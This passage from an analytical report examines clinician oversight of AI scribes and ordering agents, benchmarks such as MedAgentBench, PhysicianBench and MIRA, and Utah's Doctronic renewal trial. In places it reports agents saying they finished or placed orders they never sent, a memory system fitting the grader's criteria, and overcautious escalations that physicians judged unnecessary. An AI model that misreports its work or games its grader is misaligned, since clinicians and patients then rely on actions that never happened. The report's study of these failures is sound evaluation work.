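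Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied data, physicians left 14.9% unedited. That was not necessarily careless, since 68% of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them. The differences between physicians are more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, probably more because of habit and specialty than the quality of their drafts. Few clinicians seem to accept everything unchanged. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), only four of 207 clinicians left every section of their notes as the AI had drafted it.

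Many edits concern clinical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, sorted 713 edits from 200 notes and found that 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% concerned medicines. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose in milligrams. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study doesn't measure the errors they miss.

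The same research group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Some had found that the AI scribe put a spouse's organ transplant in the patient's history, or included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy that it picked up when a nurse came into the room. Others said the AI recorded possible diagnoses as firm ones. The clinicians could spot these mistakes because they had been at the visit. A doctor who signs an agent's refill order has usually not spoken to the patient that day, so the share of errors that doctors catch in visit notes may be a poor guide to the share they catch in orders.

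With messages, the more common problem is that clinicians don't use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all the drafts needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, reports that correcting mistakes can use up the time a draft was meant to save. A clinician who discards a draft and writes a new reply avoids the draft's errors but also gets no benefit from it.

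### Supervised and autonomous use before surgery

Bellini, Panizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*, reviewed 11 studies of language models that assess patients before an operation. The most studied task is assigning the ASA grade, an anesthesiologist's rating of a patient's general health from I (healthy) to V (unlikely to survive without the operation). Bellini and colleagues conclude that chatbots may help a supervising clinician with routine patients but should not act autonomously in complex cases.

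Bellini and colleagues found moderately encouraging evidence for supervised use. In a randomized trial of 600 patients, AI-assisted assessment gave the right ASA grade for 93.3%, compared with 91.7% for the usual in-person assessment, and took a median of three minutes instead of seven. Across the four studies in the meta-analysis, chatbots agreed with clinicians 90% of the time on average, but this estimate is extremely uncertain (confidence interval 42% to 99%), and Bellini and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Accuracy also fell by about eight percentage points with each step up in ASA grade, so the chatbots were least reliable for the sickest patients.

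There is much less evidence on autonomous use. The review calls its risk unacceptable because more than 33% of recommendations were unsafe, but this figure comes from a single study of ten simulated cases. Experts judged at least three of ChatGPT's ten anesthetic plans unsafe or non-standard. Three in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Planning an anesthetic for a complex patient is also much harder than grading a routine one. The review therefore compares an easy task done with supervision to a hard task done without it, so the comparison can't show how many errors the supervising clinician removes. The advice to supervise is sensible given how badly the chatbots did on hard cases, but it isn't based on any measurement of how well supervisors catch errors.

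### When a signature counts as authorization

A click on "approve" does not prove that a doctor made an informed decision. Liu and Liu require approval at level A2 to be explicit, informed and case-specific. A doctor meets this requirement by opening the lisinopril refill and reading the patient's message before approving the order. If the screen hides the message, the approval is still explicit and case-specific, but it is not informed, because the message contains the fact on which the decision depends.

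Software can enforce parts of the review, for example by refusing batch approvals or keeping the approval button inactive until the doctor has opened the patient's message, but it cannot make the doctor think about the message. Doctors can also get used to clicking through a forced step, particularly if it appears on every refill and rarely matters.

The distinction affects how much autonomy a system really has. If clinicians approve nearly everything unread, an agent classified as A2 works much like one at A3, which sends its orders without approval. The hospital may be worse off than with an openly autonomous agent, because it has less reason to add the automatic checks and later audits that such an agent would need. In Utah's prescription trial, by contrast, physicians stop approving renewals in advance at a defined point, so everyone knows when that check has ended.

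### Measuring the quality of review

A hospital can only measure indirectly whether its clinicians are paying attention. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they leave unchanged, since a change in these numbers could be an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. They were still studying how the vendor's editing data relate to physicians' ratings of the notes, so the measure is not yet validated.

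Override rates, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, have a similar problem. If the refill agent makes harmful errors in 2% of its proposals, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects 2% of proposals at random have the same override rate. A falling rate could mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped reading.

The time a doctor spends on a review is better at revealing inadequate checks than at confirming careful ones. A doctor who approves a refill after two seconds cannot have read both the message and the kidney test, but one who takes two minutes may have read them or may have been interrupted by a phone call.

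Blinded re-review measures the result more directly. A second clinician judges a sample of the proposals without knowing what the first one decided, and the hospital compares the two decisions. The independent ratings in the g-AMIE study were a version of this, and they showed that some edits had made the diagnosis worse, which counting edits could not have detected. Because errors are rare, though, even a sample of 500 refills gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. It would contain about ten harmful errors, and if the first reviewer had caught six, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

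Planting errors avoids this problem. A hospital could mix 100 wrong refills into a few months of ordinary work, block them from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stopped 60, the plausible range for their catch rate would narrow to between 50% and 70%. Evans and colleagues used the same approach when they slipped mammograms showing cancer into ordinary screening work. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, including its omissions, or the test would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Staff might also resent the test.

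All these methods measure review but do not by themselves improve it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to improve it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

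The gain is real but perhaps small. The physicians were working on written cases where half the recommendations were wrong, whereas in a clinic most lights would be green, and a green light on a wrong order could make the doctor less careful. The lights also depend on other models detecting the error, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital would therefore need to test such a display on its own orders before relying on it.

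### The case for imperfect review

A reviewer who catches only a third of the errors still reduces the number that reach patients by a third, provided the reviewer adds no new ones. Some reviewers do much better. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These reviewers may have done better partly because misheard words often look wrong on the page, unlike a plausible but unsuitable dose.

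Clinicians working alone also make mistakes. The physicians in the CORA study got 29.2% of the questions wrong before seeing any advice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found inaccuracies in both the AI's and their colleagues' record summaries, and rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites recent meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several diagnostic measures, although the effects varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

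Automation bias may also be weaker in real care than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the visit. Their notes did not differ detectably from those of physicians who received no assessment, which suggests they were not simply copying the chatbot's. But the trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show how physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

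Much of this evidence shows that AI helps clinicians, which does not establish that clinician sign-off improves the AI's drafts. Reviewers probably add most when they know something the system does not, like the clinicians who remembered whose transplant it was. A doctor who sees only the agent's summary of an unfamiliar patient lacks that advantage. For the dizzy patient, showing the doctor the original message would probably help more than asking the doctor to check the order more carefully.

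## Agents that place orders and write to patient records

When an agent can place orders without a doctor signing each one, safety depends much more on how reliably the agent completes every step. In tests on simulated patient records, agents complete most short tasks but fail many longer ones, and an agent given the same task twice may place different orders.

### Replacing magnesium, step by step

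Low magnesium in the blood can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and hospitals routinely give patients more. In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks an agent to check a patient's magnesium and follow the ward's rule. If a result from the last 24 hours is below 1.8 milligrams per deciliter, the patient gets 2 grams through a drip. Otherwise the agent orders nothing. This patient's level was 1.4 this morning, so the agent should place one order for 2 grams.

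The agent first has to find the right patient. A surname search may return two people, and a record number with one wrong digit may belong to someone else. An agent that picks the wrong record can do everything else correctly and still treat the wrong person. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* tested whether agents notice when patient details don't match. Six models copied diagnosis codes from visit headers into patient records, in batches of ten visits by the same patient. In some batches, the researchers altered one visit by swapping in another patient's whole header, changing one digit of the record number, or shifting the age. The agents could enter "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure. GPT-4.1 did so in 17.4% of the runs with a swapped header, but it never detected the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out some responses. Newer models may detect more mismatches,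 but a hospital would be unwise to rely on an agent alone to notice that two record numbers differ.

Next, the agent requests the magnesium results and must pick the right one. A level of 1.4 from Monday is no reason to treat the patient on Thursday, particularly if a nurse has given magnesium since. The software around the model can also keep some results from reaching it. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues limited each search to 200 entries to reduce processing, while the grading program could retrieve up to 5,000. They suspect this caused some of the agent's failures.

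The agent then decides whether to act. Chen and colleagues describe a task in which the agent should order replacement potassium and a blood test for the next morning only if the patient's potassium is low. Their agent at first ordered the test even when the potassium was normal, because it read the test as a separate request. An unneeded blood test does little harm, but the same misreading could lead to an unneeded drug.

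The magnesium dose is simple, but an agent that writes 20 grams instead of 2 makes a tenfold error that could stop the patient's breathing. A pharmacist would very probably question 20 grams. An order for 2 grams for a patient who needs none looks normal, so it may be more likely to go unquestioned. Other doses must be calculated. The potassium task calls for 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 that the level falls below 3.5, so a patient at 3.1 needs 40. Chen and colleagues gave their agent a calculator, which prevents arithmetic errors but does not stop the agent from using an old test result.

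Accuracy can also depend on how much work the agent has. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave agents batches of tasks that involved finding information, extracting it and calculating doses. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinating program gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell less, from 90.6% to 65.3%. A hospital that tests an agent on one patient at a time may therefore misjudge how it will handle a whole ward.

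The agent sends the order as a POST request, which has to contain the right type of entry and go to the right address on the server. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat a magnesium task. In one run the agent requested one gram of the drug. In another it submitted an "Observation", which records a measurement and would not have ordered anything.

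Finally, the agent reports back to the doctor. The worst error at this step is to report having placed an order that it never sent. The doctor then believes the patient is getting magnesium, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody looks for the drip or repeats the blood test. A sign-off requirement would not help, because an order that was never sent does not appear in the queue for signature.

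### How a written error spreads

An error in the record can mislead everyone who opens the chart later, and they usually have no reason to doubt it. Suppose the agent orders the magnesium for the wrong patient, and a nurse gives it. The evening doctor sees the order, assumes that the patient's magnesium was low, and stops a stomach medicine that can lower it. The discharge letter then lists low magnesium as a diagnosis, and the patient's family doctor copies it into another record. Canceling the original order at this point would not restart the stomach medicine, remove the diagnosis from either record, or get magnesium to the patient who needed it.

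Programs also read the record, and they may take an entry more literally than a person would. In one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. In one run it put both numbers under the code for the upper reading, and in another it put 118 under the code for the lower one. A doctor who saw a lower reading of 118 beside a normal history might suspect a typing error, but a refill agent reading the same entry could conclude that the patient had severe high blood pressure and needed more lisinopril.

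An entry in a patient's record can mislead later readers even when the treatment it describes is correct. Chen and colleagues asked their agent to stop a patient's drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm. The agent canceled one order for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron but missed another because that order had no drug code and named ondansetron only in free text.

Agents may also be worse at removing entries than at adding them. In another task, a patient had two orders for the blood thinner heparin, and the agent had to stop the older one. It did not use the available method, which was to submit the order with the status "canceled". That method could still fail on an ordinary FHIR server, because a POST request leaves the old order active. An agent with permission to create orders but not to change them may therefore be unable to undo its own mistake.

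It is hard to tell from simulated tests how often agents' errors spread in this way. The main benchmarks grade each task separately, so no later clinician or agent has to work with what an earlier one wrote.

### MedAgentBench and its second version

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks of ten types, set in a simulated patient record system. Some tasks only require the agent to look up information, such as a patient's latest test result. Half of the task types can involve writing to the record, for example to store a blood pressure or request a referral. The agent gets one attempt at each task. The best of the 12 models in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks.

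The benchmark never carries out what the agent writes. Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that its software only checks that a POST request is in a readable format, then reports success to the agent. The designers avoided real changes because they would require resetting the simulated server, which takes about 90 seconds to start. The score therefore measures only whether the agent produced the right request, and a hospital's system might still reject it.

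For the second version, Chen and colleagues kept the simulated record but rebuilt the agent. The original agent had to write out each web request, and small formatting mistakes often made the request fail. The new agent fills in the fields of a ready-made tool, which builds the request. It also has a calculator, a few examples of good and bad answers, and instructions to plan before acting. Using GPT-4.1, it completed 91% of the original tasks. GPT-4.1 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so the redesign may not explain the whole improvement.

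Chen and colleagues then gave the agent a memory, made up of short notes about tasks it had failed, and its success rate rose to 98%. One note dealt with an instruction to order a diabetes test if the last result was more than a year old. The instruction did not cover patients who had never had the test, and the note added that the agent should order one for them. In a hospital, an agent could learn unwritten local habits from such notes. In the benchmark, though, the language model that wrote the notes was given the grader's verdict, so some of the gain probably came from learning the grader's criteria.

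A further 300 tasks give a better idea of how well the agent handles unfamiliar work. They include checking that every patient on an opioid also has an order for naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and requesting the removal of urinary catheters after 48 hours. The agent completed 266 (88.67%). Some failures were not clinical. For example, when a patient had no heart-rate readings for two periods, the agent gave the code for "no data" once, but the grader expected it twice. Chen and colleagues think agents need to be right more than 95% of the time in clinical use. They would still have physicians make the final decision when an agent proposes to start or stop a drug.

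The agent took 8 to 21 seconds per task on average, at a cost of one to seven cents. At that speed, it could easily produce more orders than a doctor has time to check.

### Longer tasks in PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* is much harder. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for advice, and they take an average of 27 tool calls. In an example on the benchmark's website, the agent looks up a 72-year-old man's cholesterol results and the calcium score from his heart scan, estimates his risk of heart disease, and orders a statin. Unlike MedAgentBench, this test carries out the agent's orders on the simulated server and then checks that they are there. Each task has several checkpoints, with 670 across all tasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in that task.

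The table shows the three best models and the best one with downloadable weights. Each model attempted every task three times.

| Model | Average success in one attempt | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |

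GPT-5.5 failed every attempt at about 43% of the tasks and succeeded only sometimes at another 29%. A hospital that tested it once on a task from the second group could easily misjudge how reliably it performs that task.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the agents look worse than step-by-step scoring would. Tasks averaged 6.7 checkpoints, so an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete only about 46% of the tasks, if its failures were independent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. These omissions vary widely in how much they would matter to a patient.

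About half of all failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, and about a fifth involved carrying out actions. In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the main problem with actions was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order, as at the end of the magnesium example. Actions accounted for a similar share of failures in strong and weak models, so better medical reasoning may not fix this problem. Software could catch much of it by comparing the agent's note with the orders on the server.

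GPT-5.5's advantage seems to come more from thoroughness than from medical knowledge. It made 41.9 tool calls per task, compared with 16.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 25.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers compared it closely with Opus 4.6, which sometimes contradicted the chart. For example, Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a type of stomach medicine that was listed in the record.

### MIRA in 574 emergency cases

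*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results. Its agent, MIRA, handles a whole emergency visit. It questions the patient in a chat, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, requests operations and arranges admission. It works in a sandbox, a copy of a record system cut off from real care. A second language model plays the patient and answers from the history in the real patient's notes.

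The 574 cases come from patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the lungs. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 88.9% of the cases, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same sandbox and were right in 78.1%, compared with MIRA's 87.8%. A second group, mostly doctors still in training, scored 71.1%.

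MIRA's orders also matched the hospital's actual care more closely than those of the board-certified physicians. It requested 53.5% of the procedures that the patients had received, while the physicians requested 38.3%. It ordered more of the blood tests than they did, but slightly fewer scans.

The part most relevant to judging delegated action is a physician's check of 468 prescriptions for 56 patients. The physician found a wrong dose in 11 prescriptions and a wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, in 15. These rates are low per prescription, but each patient had about eight prescriptions, so as many as one patient in five could have had a wrong dose. The physician found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy conflicts or kidney-related dosing errors. That is reassuring, but with only 56 patients, the true rate of each type of error could still be as high as about 6% of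 patients.

A modified version of MIRA decided whether to admit or discharge 80 patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lungs. It admitted everyone who needed admission, along with 9 of the 42 patients who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions use up beds and carry risks, but wrongly sending home a patient with a clot is usually worse.

The simulation made the work easier in several ways. Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose admission and discharge diagnoses matched, which excluded cases where the hospital first suspected something else. The simulated patient gave clear and consistent answers. Kather (2026) explains in the study's supplement that MIRA received "N/A" when it asked for a test that the real patient never had. An agent that looked for a different illness would therefore often have found nothing, even if the idea was sensible. The physicians faced the same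 limits, so comparing MIRA with them is fairer than judging it by its raw scores. But they were working in an unfamiliar sandbox and may do better at the bedside in their own hospitals.

The simulated patients also did not change in response to treatment. MIRA received only the earliest result of each test, so a wrong drug could not worsen a later result, and MIRA never had to detect that a treatment was failing. Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, sees many reasons to consider the findings preliminary and not a reflection of real-world medicine. Ferber and colleagues themselves expect early use to focus on narrower tasks, such as listing a patient's current medicines, with a physician reviewing the work.

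### The same task five times

A single attempt cannot show whether an agent would place the same order again. In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with 50 MedAgentBench tasks, ten from each of the five types that can involve writing to the record. An agent attempted each task five times with identical input. The researchers compared its orders, including where it sent them, as well as whether it passed.

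The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters. They chose them because a hospital that could not send patient data elsewhere could run models like these on its own computers, and they compressed both to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At 0.05 the model almost always picks the most likely continuation, while at 0.7 its choices vary more. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times at each temperature, for a total of 1,000 runs.

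| Number of tasks, out of 50 | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent placed an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present in some runs and missing in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| A code, value or dose changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
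| Average pass rate per run | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied between runs in all 43 tasks where it placed any. A task counts if even one of its five runs differed, so more runs could only raise the number. The chance that any two runs of the same task produced different orders, which does not rise with the number of runs, was 78%. In the 28 tasks where the clinical content changed, a code differed in 23, a recorded value in 18, the drug in 5 and the dose in 3. Some tasks had more than one kind of difference.

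The missing orders are harder to interpret. In three of the five task types, the right response can be to order nothing, so when an order appears in only some runs, the agent may have forgotten it in the others or placed it unnecessarily. The agent gave little warning in either case. In the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order in some runs but not others, 72 runs contained no order, and in 61 of these the agent reported that it had finished.

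Some of the differences would have determined whether an order was created. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses that the agents had used on the benchmark's record server. The server created the referral at one address and returned an error at the other. In the benchmark, the agent receives a success message for both. This gives the agent too much credit, because a lost order looks like a completed one, but it also withholds the error message that might have prompted the agent to try again.

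The pass rate hid much of this variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, the orders differed across the five runs, but all five failed. One failed run might have omitted an order while another ordered the wrong thing, and these errors could have quite different consequences for a patient.

Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to this finding. These models failed most of the time, and no model passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered. (In two tasks, only the label beside an identical code changed.) The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, but not that a capable agent would place different correct orders across runs, or get the same order right on one run and wrong on another.

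The magnesium tasks were particularly hard for these models. Qwen never ordered magnesium at either temperature and passed at most 10% of those runs. At the higher temperature, Llama ordered something in eight of the ten tasks, varied its orders in all eight, and passed 18% of the runs.

Compression explains only part of the variation in Qwen's orders. When the researchers repeated the higher-temperature runs with a less compressed version of the model, it stopped sending orders to different addresses but more often left orders out in some runs. Its orders still varied between runs in 12 of the 22 tasks where it placed any, about the same proportion as before.

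Setting the temperature to zero may not be enough to keep a model's answers consistent in a hospital. In a separate check with short clinical questions, both models gave identical answers every time at zero temperature when the computer handled one request at a time. When it handled several together, as a busy hospital's server would, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one answer. The differences in wording were slight, and the researchers did not test whether orders would change too.

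The tests used MedAgentBench's original agent, which writes its own web requests. The ready-made tools in the second version would probably prevent many of the wrong addresses and unreadable requests, but might not prevent the wrong codes and values. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that their percentages apply to other models. They recommend that every benchmark repeat its tasks, report how often the orders change, and return the same errors a real server would.

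### Newer models and real patients

Larger models are not perfectly consistent either. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 46.3% of tasks in one attempt, but on only 28.0% in all three. *PhysicianBench* reports only success and failure, so it does not show how often a large model changes the drug or the dose when it repeats a task.

The models in *PhysicianBench* date from the first months of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Scores on MedAgentBench rose quickly from about 70% to 91%, so 46% is a poor estimate of what the best agents can do at the end of the year. More recent evidence suggests that one weakness persisted at least into the summer. In August, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agentic systems on 750 real patient cases. All of them committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. For some systems, up to one in five correct answers rested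 on a line of investigation that the case writers had ruled out. Such an agent might replace the magnesium based on an old result when it should have asked for a new one.

The benchmarks can also discourage agents from asking questions. The instructions for the second MedAgentBench agent forbid clarifying questions to the user and require it always to give an answer. In a hospital, the safest response to an unclear instruction is often to ask the doctor. An agent that does well in the test may therefore be too ready to act on a ward, while an agent that scores badly because it asks may be safer than its score suggests.

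None of these tests measures harm to patients. A failure rate is at best a rough guide to p in the earlier formula, the chance of a harmful error, because some failures are only formatting errors and some passed tasks may contain a danger that the grader did not look for. The tests include no pharmacists, nurses or patients who might notice a mistake, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors people would catch or reverse, or how badly the remaining ones would hurt anyone. If an agent reports a magnesium order that it never sent, the benchmark counts one failed task, whether a nurse would notice within the hour or the patient would go untreated until their heart rhythm became unstable.

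## Utah's trial of automated prescription renewal

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also runs a health chatbot open to the public. Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product. Doctronic plans to stop having physicians approve renewals in advance, which would turn the system from a supervised agent into one that takes delegated actions. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the results from that period are for the supervised version.

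### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the rules of the service. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. A patient creates an account, reads a notice that they are dealing with AI, and proves their identity through an outside verification company. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on the label is the patient's. If it can't do this, the patient gets an email address for technical support.

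Next, the system queries Surescripts, a national network that supplies pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether they have any new symptoms or side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. It then compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates. It should also escalate when the information conflicts or the patient asks for a human.

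An approved renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days. It is marked as AI-generated when it reaches the pharmacy, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI does not clear.

The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its action scope is therefore narrow, but the 192 eligible drugs are varied and include both vitamin E and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

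Lisinopril is also on the list. If the dizzy patient from the earlier example mentions the dizziness when asked about side effects, Doctronic's system should escalate. If the patient blames the heat and answers no, the system may well renew the drug, because dispensing records contain no blood-pressure readings and the system, unlike the agent in that example, usually can't see the patient's full record.

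### Three stages, and the one the trial has reached

| Stage | Cases | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterward |
| 3 | All later cases | Review 5–10% of renewals each month, and analyze escalated cases every quarter |

Accounts differ on what counts toward the 250. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients. Medical Economics reported that the system could act alone in a drug group after 250 decisions in that group. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in all nine groups before the trial could leave the first stage. The difference matters for the riskier drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the group for blood thinners and similar medicines, so physicians could review 250 patients and see very few who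 take one. Counting by group would have them check at least 2,250 cases in advance.

The second stage is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a review of 10% of cases at that stage, not all of them.

In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians were reviewing all orders and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. About a month later, Fierce Healthcare still placed the trial in its first stage, and Nonalgorithmic's November account does not mention a move to the second. When Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with no doctor required, it was describing the planned service, not the one patients were using. On Liu and Liu's scale, the planned service is at A3 and the one in use was at A2.

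The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 100 requests.

| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
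|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 72 |
| Physician agreed (91% of these) | 66 |
| Physician wanted more information (9%) | 6 |
| AI escalated (28%) | 28 |
| Physician agreed (69% of these) | 19 |
| Physician found it overly cautious (31%) | 9 |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests. Of the two kinds of disagreement, an unnecessary escalation takes up the patient's time and perhaps causes a few missed doses, whereas an unsuitable renewal could leave a patient on a harmful drug for three months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's AI office, which called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If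 tuning removed only the escalations that physicians found unnecessary, the approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. In practice, tuning would probably also let some unsuitable renewals through.

Doctronic has also publicized a 97% agreement rate. When a physician did not approve a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. This method can only raise the agreement rate, because renewals that the first physician approved were not reviewed again. A second physician might have objected to some of those.

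The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned of a recent hospital stay, the physician probably didn't either, and both could make the same mistake. Some physicians did notice gaps and withheld approval, asking for things like laboratory results, which suggests that they were not approving renewals without checking them. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, objected in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. It wanted evaluators to also check whether the AI misses clinically important problems.

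Before the launch, Doctronic's application also relied on indirect evidence, a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI and the clinicians gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether an old prescription still suits a patient.

### 2,317 requests and 13 safety flags

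In October, KUER, a public radio station, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the service received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI.

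The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests, or at most 26%, far below the 72% that it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two percentages may have different denominators. Patients who asked for a drug that was not on the list, failed the identity check or gave up halfway would count as requests but might never get a clinical decision. If the AI approved 72% of the cases it decided and completed about 600, it decided only about 830. Most requests would then have ended before the AI made a clinical decision, the step that the published agreement rates describe.

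If the 13 flagged renewals were among the 600, they make up a little over 2%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 4%. This roughly matches the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician approved in the five-month results. Advance review should have stopped the flagged renewals from reaching a pharmacy. Without it, about one in fifty renewals would have gone out against the judgment of both physicians, though these would not necessarily have harmed patients. In an update about three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

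The state has begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Independent reviewers could correct for any leniency among the company's physicians, but they need access to more than the transcript to find what the AI missed.

Even a perfect review of this many cases would reveal little about rare harms. If none of 600 renewals causes serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. A common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of cases to get this upper limit. For the 250 cases in one drug group, the limit is about 1 in 83. If one in 2,000 renewals of a blood thinner led to a serious bleed that a careful doctor would have prevented, there would be an 88% chance that the first 250 cases included no such bleed, and a 54% chance that the first 1,250 included none.

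In the third stage, reviewers would examine more cases but a smaller share of all renewals. At 1,000 renewals a month, with one dangerous error per 1,000, a monthly sample of 5–10% would find one such error every 10 to 20 months on average. Complaints and hospital reports might reveal others sooner. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it learns of, and an emergency doctor who treats a bleeding patient may not know who renewed the drug.

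Doctronic has also said that there were no adverse events. Because a physician approved every renewal, this is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The 13 flagged cases are better evidence of how the AI would do by itself.

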